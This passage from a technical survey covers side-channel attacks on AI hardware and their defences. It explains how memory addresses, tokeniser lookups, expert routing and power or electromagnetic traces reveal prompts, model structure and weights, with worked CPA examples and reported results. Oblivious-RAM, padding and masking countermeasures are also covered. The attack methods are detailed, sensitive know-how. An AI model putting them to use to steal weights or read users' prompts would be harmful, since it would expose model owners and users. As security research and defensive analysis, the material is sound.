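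Some accelerators reduce memory traffic by not writing zeros, which also leaks information about the weights. Suppose the attacker sets every pixel except one to zero. An output that depends on that pixel is then f(wx + b), where x is the pixel's value, w is the weight applied to it, b is the filter's bias, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The attacker varies x until the number of values written changes, which happens where wx + b = 0. If this happens at x = 2, then w = −b/2. Repeating this for other pixels gives the filter's weights as multiples of its bias.

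Later researchers extended both ideas. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, both on accelerators that keep weights on the chip for as long as possible and on those that keep running totals there instead. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) describes an attack called HuffDuff, which uses inputs with a single 1 among zeros and works out the filter sizes from the volume of non-zero data that follows.

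Size seems a weak protection for a large language model's structure, although Shrivastava and Sarangi think such models are too big for this kind of attack. A language model usually repeats the same block dozens of times, and repetition cut SqueezeNet's candidate structures to nine. Better reasons not to worry are that many models have public structures and that a data-centre GPU reads its weights from HBM, inside the package. The attack is better suited to cameras and cars, where an accelerator may use separate memory chips.

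### Reading a prompt from table lookups

An attacker who can see which memory addresses a processor reads can work out the text given to a language model, even if the memory's contents are encrypted. The model starts by fetching a list of numbers for each token from a table with one row per token. Suppose each row has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total. If the processor reads a row that starts 122,880,000 bytes into the table, the attacker divides by 8,192 and gets token 15,000. The model's vocabulary, which is often public, shows what text that token stands for.

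This attack requires knowing where the table is in memory. The operating system may scatter the table's pages across physical memory, so the starting address isn't always enough. An attacker who can send prompts can learn which addresses known tokens produce, and this mapping stays valid until the table moves.

The read also has to reach memory for a probe on the bus to see it. A table with 100,000 rows takes about 819 MB, too much for most processor caches, but rows for common words may stay in the cache and never appear on the bus. A probe would then tend to miss "the" and catch rare names, unless the attacker could also clear the cache. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports the same leak in models running on users' own computers, where the cache reveals the addresses. If a GPU holds the table in HBM, the reads never leave the GPU package.

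A GPU server still has an exposed step, because the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, normally runs on the CPU. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through the string "_BPE", where the underscore stands for a space. The tokeniser looks up the four characters, then looks up each neighbouring pair (_B, BP and PE) in a table of permitted merges. If it next looks up "_B" together with "P", the attacker knows that "_" and "B" have merged. By following the addresses to the end, the attacker learns the final tokens, "_B" and "PE".

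*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) demonstrates this attack on an Intel TDX virtual machine, using only software on the host. The text recovered from a single trace per prompt was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The memory stayed encrypted throughout. This attack threatens prompts on GPU servers more directly than observing lookups in the model's own table does.

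### Models that read only some of their weights

Some software skips weights that won't affect the result. In many models, the activation function f turns most of a layer's outputs into zeros, so the next step doesn't need the weights that would multiply them. The weights the processor reads therefore depend on the token. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, ran models this way on the CPU of a TDX machine and used page blocking to follow the reads. Watching 100 neurons (individual outputs) in the first layer was enough to rebuild prompts and replies with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures overlap in wording, and 1 is a perfect match.

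The attacker runs a copy of the same model, ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood, and tries them in order until one activates the same neurons as in the victim's model. This requires the base model's weights. Fine-tuning the model privately offered little protection, because the attack worked again when the attacker monitored 400 neurons. The monitoring slowed the victim by 3.7 to 7.2%, which a customer could easily overlook. Reading every weight every time would close this leak but give up the speed gained by skipping some.

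In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, for each token, and the model skips the rest. Each expert has its own region of memory, so the addresses can show which ones the router picked. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. There are 35,960 possible picks per layer, so one layer's choice carries at most about 15 bits of information and all 24 together carry at most 363. The real total is lower because the choices are related, but identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

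A small neural network that used one token's selections at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, and a larger one that used the selections from a whole 32-token passage identified 91.2%. However, Nuriyev and Kulp started from complete records of the selections and did not collect them from memory traffic. They also did not test the method on long passages or with some layers missing.

Real traffic would usually reveal less, because a server that processes several tokens together can read an expert's weights once for all the tokens that need them. With 32 tokens and evenly spread choices, it would read about 99% of the experts in a layer, and the weight addresses would reveal little about any one token. This can happen even with a single user, because a model normally processes a prompt's tokens together. The addresses of intermediate results might still show how the server sorted the tokens.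 The leak should be clearest when a model writes a reply for one user, one token at a time, with the experts in ordinary memory because the GPU is too small to hold them.

*When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) considers whether routing records, which may put prompts at risk, also show that a particular text was in a model's private fine-tuning data. Reading all 32 experts every time would hide which ones the model chose, but it would mean reading eight times as many expert weights and would remove most of the benefit of having experts. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest milder measures, such as dummy work or periodically swapping the experts' identities, but have not measured their overhead.

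### Making addresses independent of the secret

Processor makers largely leave this problem to programmers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a reply to Hornetz and colleagues, states that software inside the protected machine can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known behaviour that AMD does not promise SEV-SNP will stop.

The simplest software defence is to read the whole table for every lookup and keep only the wanted row. *OLIVE* (2022), a design for training models on data from many users, uses the term "oblivious" for programs whose traces look the same for any two inputs of equal length. Reading the 819 MB token table once at 100 GB per second takes about 8 milliseconds, so a thousand-token prompt would take about 8 seconds unless the software handled all its tokens in one pass. A model can also compute each token's numbers from a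 hash instead of looking them up in the table, but that requires changing the model.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which data a program is accessing by moving the data around, so the program doesn't have to read everything. In the tree version, the program spreads N encrypted blocks over a binary tree and assigns each block to a random leaf. To fetch a block, it reads every node on the path from the root to that leaf. It then assigns the block a new random leaf and puts it back when a suitable path has room. An observer sees a random path each time, whether the program fetches the same block twice or two different blocks.

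A tree with 131,072 leaves has 18 levels. With four blocks per node, each fetch reads 72 blocks to get one. Doubling the number of leaves adds one level, so the number of blocks read per fetch grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. The program also has to look up each block's current leaf, and inside a TEE an observer can watch that lookup too. The usual remedy is to keep the list of leaves in further, smaller ORAMs, which raises the overhead to roughly the square of the logarithm.

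Lee and colleagues found that a tuned tree ORAM slowed a tokeniser by a factor of 19.3 and made users wait, on average, 3.1 times as long for the first token of a reply. Hornetz and colleagues described the overhead of their oblivious tokeniser as acceptable, but Lee and colleagues put that overhead at 53 to 369 times and called it impractical.

Their alternative, OTRO, uses an older design called square-root ORAM. The program shuffles the table together with some dummy entries and keeps the entries it has already fetched in a small store called the stash. For each lookup, it scans the whole stash and then reads one entry from the shuffled table. If the wanted entry was in the stash, it reads an unused dummy; otherwise, it reads the wanted entry. It therefore never reads the same place in the table twice before the next reshuffle. Reshuffling is slow, but a tokeniser never changes its tables,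 so OTRO can keep a few dozen shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones while the GPU works on an earlier part of the prompt.

On three of the four models tested, OTRO added no delay for prompts of 100,000 words. At 2,000 words it roughly doubled the wait for the first token, though that wait was only about a quarter of a second. The copies took 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory. OTRO doesn't hide the prompt's length, which can help an attacker who has a list of likely prompts. In a set of 20,000 chatbot prompts, knowing only a prompt's length in bytes narrowed the possibilities, on average, to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts.

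### Cheaper protection for neural accelerators

ORAM would be wasteful for protecting an ordinary layer's weights, because the accelerator reads all of them whatever the input, and the order of the reads reveals nothing about the input. The owner may still want to hide the size and arrangement of the layers.

*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) first used the regularity of neural networks to reduce the overhead of encryption. Because the accelerator follows a fixed pattern, a small circuit can compute how many times it has written each piece of data, so the chip doesn't have to store the counters that made Intel's older encryption hard to scale. Each write gets a fresh ciphertext, and the chip checks integrity and freshness for a whole layer at a time. In simulation, Seculator was 16% faster than its closest competitor.

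The basic design leaves the addresses visible. A variant, Seculator+, disguises each layer's size with junk data. This padding can add a lot of work. For example, padding a 32 × 32 image to 192 × 192 means handling 36 times as many pixels. Padding also may not be enough. Two years later, Shrivastava and Sarangi pointed out in *NeuroPlug* that it doesn't hide how often the accelerator reads each value or which layer uses another's output.

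An attacker can also average out random dummy traffic, because the real size of a layer stays the same from run to run. If a design adds 22,400 dummy accesses on average, an attacker who learns that number can subtract it from the average count over many runs. Shrivastava and Sarangi broke six published defences in at most 60,000 runs each, which they estimated would take eight to ten hours on a real chip.

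NeuroPlug compresses the data and packs it into bins of equal size, with some empty space in each. The attacker then observes

Y = CX + N

where X is the real amount of data, C is the compression ratio and N is the added noise. C depends on the data and the layer, so averaging does not reveal X. Every bin also takes the same time to process. By their estimate, an attacker would face about 10²⁶ possible structures for AlexNet, compared with 24 in the attack by Hua and colleagues. That figure depends on how well the attacker can guess C from similar networks, so it is less certain than the strength of a cipher.

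An observer can still see that a network protected by NeuroPlug has bypass connections, although finding where they start is hard. Neither design protects against power or electromagnetic measurements. Seculator also does not cover networks that skip values such as zeros, the case in which Hua and colleagues recovered weights. The researchers evaluated both designs in simulation on image classifiers, which have no token table to protect.

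### Keeping the addresses inside the package

Another option is to put the sensitive lookups in memory whose addresses are hard to observe. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for an oblivious key-value store, a database that finds a record by its name. Most of the data stays in ordinary memory, in bins that the accelerator reads whole and reshuffles, while HBM holds the table that shows which bin contains each record. Earlier designs assumed only a small private memory, and their memory traffic could not grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of records. With a larger private memory, BOLT's traffic grows only with the logarithm of that logarithm. For a billion records, the base-2 logarithm is about 30, and the logarithm of 30 is about 5. On a programmable chip, BOLT answered queries up to 480 times faster than earlier oblivious stores.

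BOLT depends on nobody opening the package. Hiding the HBM wires is also not enough if drivers on the CPU manage the accelerator's memory, because the drivers' activity can reveal what the accelerator is doing. Guo and colleagues therefore moved memory management onto the accelerator. Moving the tokeniser to a GPU would hide its lookups too, but Lee and colleagues found that the tokeniser ran about 630 times slower there, because each merge depends on the one before and GPUs are poor at sequential work.

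## How power and electromagnetic measurements reveal data

Memory encryption and address hiding protect data entering or leaving a chip. Inside the chip, the arithmetic units work on plaintext, and the current they draw depends slightly on the values they handle. Someone who measures that current, or the electromagnetic field around it, can recover data that never leaves the package.

### Why the current depends on the data

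A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire. A transistor changes a wire from 0 to 1 by connecting it to the power supply, which lets charge flow in. Another transistor changes it back by letting the charge drain away. Charging a wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad to one volt takes about 6,000 electrons, while a wire that keeps its value needs almost none. The more bits change at once, the more current the chip draws.

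Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for this switching power:

P = αCV²f

Here α is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. C, V and f hardly change over a few clock cycles, so the data affects the power mainly through α. Transistors also leak some current when nothing switches. In chips with very small transistors, the power lost to leakage can be as large as the switching power, but the standard attacks rely on the switching.

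A current also creates a magnetic field. When the current changes, the field changes too and induces a voltage in any nearby coil. The same analysis therefore works on a trace (a recording made during one run) of either the current or the field.

### Reading one trace, and averaging thousands

In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) put a small resistor in a smartcard's power line and recorded the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. In one trace of the card running DES, an older encryption standard, they could see all 16 rounds of the cipher. Looking more closely, they could tell whether the processor had jumped to a different part of the program. If a key bit decides whether the processor jumps, the trace reveals that bit directly.

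Kocher and colleagues call this simple power analysis. Making an RSA signature, for example, involves raising a number to a secret exponent. A simple program goes through the exponent's bits, squaring a running result for each bit and also multiplying when the bit is 1. If the two operations look different in the trace, "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" means the bits are 1, 0, 1. Programmers can prevent this by running the same instructions whatever the secret is. An ordinary neural network layer already runs the same instructions whatever its weights are, so reading a trace by eye may show the order of the layers but not the weights.

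The data values themselves have a much smaller effect. On one card, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the normal variation at that moment. Kocher and colleagues found such effects by averaging many traces, a method they named differential power analysis (DPA).

The attacker records traces of a thousand or more encryptions and keeps the ciphertexts. For each guess at six bits of the key, the attacker computes one bit that the card would have handled in the last round if the guess were right. They sort the traces into two piles by the value of this bit and subtract one pile's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random, so the difference shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traces. If the guess is right, the difference still has a spike at the moments when the card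 handled that bit.

Differential power analysis (DPA) is practical because the attacker can work on six key bits at a time. Guessing eight groups of six bits separately takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, while guessing all 48 bits together would take about 280 trillion. The attacker can then find the remaining eight key bits in at most 256 more attempts. Kocher and colleagues used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products.

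### Predicting the effect of a whole number

DPA predicts one bit and treats the other bits that the chip handles at the same time as random, though they often aren't. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) explains why wrong guesses can then produce "ghost peaks", sometimes larger than the right guess's peak. For one of the lookup tables in DES, two key guesses give the same predicted bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs, so both produce a peak.

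Their alternative, correlation power analysis (CPA), predicts the effect of a whole number. It uses one of two simple models of how a chip leaks:

- The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its binary digits are 1. The Hamming weight of 10110010 is 4.
- The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many digits differ. Between 10110010 and 11011001 it is 5, so replacing one with the other flips five bits.

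Brier and colleagues write the measured power W as

W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

where D is the new value and R is the value that was on the same wires before. H counts the bits in which they differ, a is the power per flipped bit, and b is everything else, including noise. If the chip resets the wires to zero before each new value, R is 0 and the Hamming distance is the same as the Hamming weight. The formula treats a change from 0 to 1 like a change from 1 to 0, although the two draw slightly different amounts of power. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a later model that gives them different values.

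The attacker doesn't need to know R in advance. On an 8-bit chip, an attacker can try all 256 possible values of R and keep the one that best fits the measured power. Brier and colleagues had an 8-bit chip load a byte, combine it with a constant and store the result, for all 256 values of the byte. The measured power matched the model at two moments, first with R equal to the byte's address in memory and then with R equal to the code of the next instruction. The chip was sending addresses, data and instructions one after another over the same wires.

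To measure the fit, CPA uses the correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of bits for trace i, wᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and w̄ are their averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line. The attacker doesn't need to know a or the average of b, because neither affects the result as long as a is positive. On many unprotected chips, Brier and colleagues often got correlations between 0.6 and more than 0.9.

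### CPA on a single weight

The attacker first chooses an intermediate value that depends on a known input and a small piece of the secret, such as the product of one input and one weight in a neural network. Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker supplies the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The chip computes 3, 9, 15 and 21, which in binary are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101. Their Hamming weights are 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the chip leaks the Hamming weight and there is no noise, the measured power follows the same pattern.

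The attacker then computes the products for each possible weight, counts their 1 bits, and correlates these predictions with the measurements.

| Guess | Products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 7, 21, 35, 49 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Undefined |

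For guess 1, the predictions differ from their average by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The measurements differ from their average by −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. Multiplying the corresponding differences and adding the products gives 1. The sums of the squared differences are 2 and 2.75, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 2.75), or about 0.43.

The last step is to rank the guesses. Guesses 3 and 6 tie for any input, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. More traces would not separate them. Guess 7 has no correlation score at first because its four predictions are all the same, but adding a fifth input of 9 gives it a score of 0.56, which rules it out.

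The attacker can separate 3 from 6 by targeting a different intermediate value, such as the running total to which the chip adds each product. If the total was already 1, a weight of 3 gives 4, 10, 16 and 22, with Hamming weights 1, 2, 1 and 3. A weight of 6 gives 7, 19, 31 and 43, with Hamming weights 3, 3, 5 and 4. The correlation between these two patterns is about −0.09, so the attacker can tell them apart.

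A real trace has thousands of points, and the attacker may not know which one records the multiplication. The attacker therefore calculates the correlation at every point for every guess. The highest correlation gives the weight and the moment the chip used it.

Wrong guesses are easier to rule out for ciphers such as AES than for neural networks. If a chip only combines a key byte with a message byte by exclusive or, a guess with one wrong bit out of eight still reaches three quarters of the right guess's correlation. But AES then puts the result through a lookup table designed to scramble it, after which nearby guesses look unrelated. CPA on AES usually targets this table's output. Neural network arithmetic has no such step, and Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding in floating-point sums makes still more weights indistinguishable.

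### How many traces an attack needs

Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, developed a statistical method for calculating how many measurements an attack needs, so that designers could compare defences before building a chip. The rule that researchers commonly associate with this work is

n = 3 + 8 · ( z / ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) )²

where n is the number of traces, r is the correlation for the right guess, and z sets how sure the attacker wants to be.

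The formula follows from a standard result in statistics. If an experimenter calculates a correlation r from n traces, the quantity ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) across repeated experiments. The attacker compares two such quantities, one for the right guess and one for a wrong guess whose true correlation is 0, so the variance of the difference is about 2/(n − 3). Setting the expected difference equal to z standard deviations gives the formula.

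With z = 3.719, the right guess scores higher than any particular wrong one 99.99% of the time. This takes about 2,750 traces at a correlation of 0.1 and about 277,000 at 0.01. For a small correlation r, the number of traces n is about 28/r², so a correlation ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many traces.

The correlation r depends on the noise. The Hamming weight of a random 8-bit value has a variance of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the effect of 10 flipped bits, r is √(2/102), or 0.14, and the attack takes about 1,400 traces. Doubling the noise raises the number of traces to about 5,500.

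Other activity on the chip is also noise. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* calls this switching noise and distinguishes it from the electronic noise of the circuit and equipment. Suppose a processor handles 32 bits at once and the attacker can predict only four. In theory, the correlation is √8 times smaller than if the attacker could predict all 32, so the attack takes eight times as many traces. Brier and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.20 in such a case, a little below the 0.26 they expected. On a GPU, thousands of arithmetic units switch together, and an attacker who can predict only a few of them faces the same problem on a much larger scale.

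The rule works only if wrong guesses have correlations near zero. It would be badly wrong for the example above, where guess 6 ties with the right answer no matter how many traces the attacker collects. The rule is for CPA, and a better attack may need fewer traces.

### Learning how a chip leaks from a copy

CPA assumes that the chip leaks a Hamming weight or distance. An attacker who can get an identical device and choose its secrets can measure the leakage instead, which is called profiling. They record many traces for each value of a secret byte. The average trace and the typical variation around it form a template for that value. The attacker then records a trace from the victim's device and works out which template makes it most likely. Kocher and colleagues reported that a template version of their attack found DES keys on most smartcards with fewer than 15 traces.

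Building 256 templates requires many recorded traces. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer for AES on an 8-bit chip. It models the power at each moment as a constant plus a separate contribution from each of eight bits, and fits these nine numbers to the measurements. An attacker can also train a neural network to classify traces, using traces whose secret values are known. The network can learn to combine information from many moments in a trace, and it can often cope with small timing shifts that would blur an average.

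Profiling works less well when the attacker's copy of the chip differs from the target, and even two chips of the same type differ slightly. Commercial accelerators still suit profiling, because anyone who owns the same model of GPU as the victim can load weights they choose and record as many labelled traces as they like.

A designer may therefore want a figure that holds for every attack. de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of measurements an attack needs, whatever its method of analysis and even if the attacker has the best possible knowledge of the device. The bound depends on the mutual information between a trace and the key, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. As a rough illustration, if each trace reveals at most 0.01 bits about an 8-bit piece of a key, no attacker can reliably identify that piece with fewer than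 about 800 traces. It is difficult to show that a real chip leaks so little.

### Where the attacker measures

The classic approach is to put a probe on the power supply. The attacker has to open the case and reach the circuit board, but not the inside of the chip. In 1999 Kocher and colleagues found suitable recording devices for less than $400. The main drawback is that the probe measures the total current of everything on that supply line. A GPU that uses a kilowatt at about one volt draws around a thousand amperes, and the attacker is looking for the effect of a few bits. Capacitors beside the chip also supply short bursts of current, which smooths out what a probe further away can record.

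A small coil over the chip avoids part of this problem. It responds most strongly to currents directly below it, so the attacker can move it until the relevant circuit's signal stands out. The coil doesn't have to touch any wiring, but it has to be within millimetres of the chip, and on a server the heat sink is in the way. Removing the heat sink without overheating the GPU is awkward, and a technician would have trouble justifying its removal.

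An antenna needs no contact, but the signal weakens quickly with distance. Close to a small loop of current, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so moving a coil from one centimetre away to ten makes the field a thousand times weaker. If the noise stayed the same and was already much stronger than the signal, an attacker would need about a million times as many traces. Attacks from further away usually measure how the data slightly changes a stronger signal that carries better, such as the chip's clock. Kocher and colleagues noted that a simple AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices.

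Software can sometimes do the measuring. Many processors estimate their own power use so that the system can manage heat and energy, and programs can read the estimates. Intel's version, RAPL, updates only about once a millisecond, during which a processor goes through millions of clock cycles, so the attacker has to make the victim repeat the same operation many times. An attacker who cannot read the estimates may still be able to learn about power use by timing a task, because a processor slows down when it reaches its power limit, and the time the task takes then depends on how much power it uses.

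In *Collide+Power*, Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues (2023) used such signals to target data in a processor's cache. The attacker fills part of the cache with a known value, which the victim's data then replaces. The power this takes depends on how many bits differ between the two. By repeating this with different known values, the attacker can run CPA against a secret that stays the same. In principle this works on any modern CPU, whatever program the victim is running, but it is extremely slow. Kogler and colleagues estimated that recovering one bit would take more than a year when the attacker had to bring the victim's data into the cache from another security domain and could measure only the slowdown.

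Software access matters for AI servers because an attacker can use it without visiting the machine. Linux now normally lets only administrators read the RAPL counters, which stops an ordinary co-tenant but not the cloud operator. The slowdown is harder to hide. So far, though, anyone who can reach the hardware gets far better data with a probe or coil.

### Hiding the signal

Hiding makes the effect of the data harder to find. A designer can reduce the signal with shielding, or with circuits that flip the same number of bits whatever the data. They can also add noise, for example with circuits that switch at random. Either measure lowers the correlation, and the number of traces an attacker needs rises with the inverse square of the correlation. Halving the signal or doubling the noise therefore means an attack needs about four times as many traces. Kocher and colleagues warned that designers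 generally cannot reduce the signal to zero, so an attacker with enough traces can still succeed.

Shuffling changes the order of operations from run to run. If a chip processes 16 values in random order, then at any fixed moment it is handling the value the attacker wants in only one run out of 16. The correlation at that moment is 16 times smaller, so the attack needs 256 times as many traces. But the attacker can add up the measurements from all 16 moments in each trace. The sum always includes the wanted value's contribution but has 16 times the noise variance, so the correlation is only four times smaller and the attack needs only 16 times as many traces.

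Random delays have a similar weakness, because signal processing can sometimes realign the traces. Kocher and colleagues knew of several vulnerable products that had passed security reviews because the reviewers processed their data naively, and they recommended that testers be able to switch random timing off to see how much the chip leaks without it.

### Masking the values

Masking changes the numbers that the chip handles by splitting each secret value into random shares and computing on the shares separately. To mask a weight of 3 with 8-bit arithmetic, where totals wrap around at 256, the chip could pick the random number 200 and use the shares 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 5, it multiplies each share by 5 and gets 232 and 39 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the correct product. Each run uses a new random number,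 so each share on its own is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 255. An attacker who predicts the product of the weight and the input therefore finds no correlation between that prediction and the measurements at any single moment.

The attacker has to combine measurements of the two shares. A secret bit s can be split into a random bit and a second bit that differs from it only if s is 1. If s is 1, exactly one of the shares is 1, so the total number of 1s is always one. If s is 0, the shares are equal, so the total is either zero or two. The average total is one in both cases, but the total varies only when s is 0. Without noise, the attacker could read s from one trace by adding the two measurements.

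Noise makes combining measurements much harder, because the attacker usually has to multiply them, which multiplies their noise too. When the noise is large, the number of traces needed grows roughly with the noise variance raised to the power of the number of shares. If the noise variance is 100 times that of the signal, each extra share makes the attack around 100 times longer. Masking therefore depends on having enough noise and works best together with hiding. Brier and colleagues concluded that none of these defences was secure alone, but that combining at least two was "practically dissuasive". In *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011), Moradi, Mischke and Paar tested masking, shuffling and added noise on a programmable chip and found that an attack needed more traces.

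Masking a multiplication by a known input takes at least twice the arithmetic, plus a supply of fresh random numbers. Operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero require more computation, because the chip cannot apply them to each share separately. Masking is also easy to get wrong. If the shares combine by exclusive or and the chip overwrites one with the other in the same register, the bits that flip are exactly the 1 bits of the secret. Leakage of the Hamming distance then reveals the secret's Hamming weight, so ordinary CPA works again.

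Kocher and colleagues also suggested limiting how many useful traces an attacker can collect. A device can stop using a key after a set number of uses, or regularly replace the key with a hash of itself so that partial information about the old key becomes useless. This works well for cryptographic keys, including those that protect stored weights. But the weights themselves have to stay the same for the model to keep working, and a model in a car or camera may run many times a second for years.

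## What power and electromagnetic measurements have recovered from neural networks

An attacker who owns a device can collect traces from it for as long as it works. On small processors, this has been enough to copy whole networks. On GPUs, researchers have recovered the structure of networks, but the weights of only the first layer or two. The effort depends heavily on what the attacker wants to recover. A $3 sensor can reveal a network's structure, but recovering its exact weights can take millions of traces.

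### Structure

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions and the weights of small networks by measuring the processor without altering it. In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) explain the steps. A simple processor computes one neuron at a time, so its trace shows a run of multiplications, then the activation function, then the next run. The attacker counts the runs to get the number of neurons and identifies each activation function by how long it takes. On one small ARM processor, the sigmoid function took about 30 times as long as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, took about 140 times as long as ReLU.

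Correlation power analysis (CPA) can show where one layer ends and the next begins. Counting neurons isn't enough, because a layer of six neurons looks the same as two layers of three. The attacker knows the network's input, which the first-layer neurons work on, so their power draw correlates strongly with predictions based on that input, while second-layer neurons work on the first layer's outputs and show only a weak correlation. After recovering the first layer's weights, the attacker can compute those outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

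A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once, so nobody can count a network's neurons by eye in a power trace. But it still runs the network's layers one after another. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 induction sensor to a GPU's power cable and recovered the detailed structure of a broad range of networks, including random designs. The attacker needs access to the cable, but not to the chip or circuit board. Software that reads a processor's own power estimates can also reveal structure, though Qaiss and colleagues doubt that these readings are detailed enough to reveal weights.

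*Kraken* cites earlier researchers who recovered the structure of image classifiers from a GPU's radiation without getting close to the chip. The GPU radiates much more strongly at its memory's frequency than at its core clock's. The memory signal helps an attacker tell one operation from another, but it probably doesn't help them read the values inside an operation.

An attacker targeting a programmable chip, or FPGA, may also want to know how the designer laid out the hardware. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, studied accelerators that process all of a network's layers at once, with each layer working on different data. They built eight versions of one accelerator for a five-layer digit classifier, combining four levels of parallelism with two of numerical precision. Their sensor was a small circuit on the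 same chip that responded to changes in the supply voltage, so an attacker who shares an FPGA with the victim would not need to touch it.

After training on labelled traces from all eight versions, their software identified the victim's settings from a single trace with more than 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces, each with a different unknown input, removed the remaining errors. The whole attack took less than half a second. However, the attacker already knew the model, the design software and the possible settings, so the software only had to choose among the eight versions. The attack is mainly useful as preparation for extracting the weights, which requires knowing how many of them the chip handles at once.

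### Weights

Once the attacker knows a network's structure, they can recover its weights one at a time. Ganesan and colleagues recovered every weight exactly from a hundred power traces of an ARM microcontroller running a network with 32 inputs, ten hidden neurons and five outputs. A larger network of this kind would not need more traces, because the attacker reuses the same ones for each weight. *CSI Neural Network* had needed several hundred traces and made small errors, partly because it dealt with floating-point numbers and noisier electromagnetic measurements.

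Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to GPUs in *BarraCUDA*. They attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which manufacturers put in cameras, robots and drones. They removed the heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors beside the chip. They targeted the running total to which the GPU adds each product, so that each step involved only one unknown weight.

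A 16-bit floating-point weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. *Kraken* extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices and perform most of the computation in language models.

| | Horvath and colleagues, Jetson Nano | Horvath and colleagues, Jetson Orin Nano | *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
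| Arithmetic units | General-purpose | General-purpose | Tensor Cores |
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 8-bit integers |
| Layers recovered | First two | First | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Traces | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

The attackers knew a lot in advance. Horvath and colleagues knew the network's structure, had an identical device to practise on, and gave the network random weights instead of training it. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attacker in *Kraken* also knew the weights that came before the one under attack.

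Integer weights were harder to recover past the first layer. One instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to a running total, so an attacker would normally have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. In the first layer, Horvath and colleagues avoided this by using images with a single colour channel, so that only one weight mattered at a time. *Kraken* set three of the four inputs to zero. In a deeper layer, the attacker would have to find images that make the earlier layers produce zeros in the right places, and nobody has shown that this works reliably.

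Time also limits the attack. On the older Jetson Nano, collecting the traces took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and each weight then took six minutes to compute. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, although an attacker could divide the work among many. Horvath and colleagues thought that they lacked the resources to make a complete copy, but that a well-funded company or a state would have them. They reported the problem to NVIDIA, which advised users to prevent physical access.

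*Kraken* needed fewer traces than earlier attacks because it used more of the information in each one. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different rows of inputs. Earlier attacks predicted the bit flips for one of those results and treated the rest as noise, while *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all 16. It also combines measurements from different points in a trace where the GPU reuses the same weight. Combining three such points was enough to identify one weight after about 10,000 traces.

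### Why a whole network is harder than its first layer

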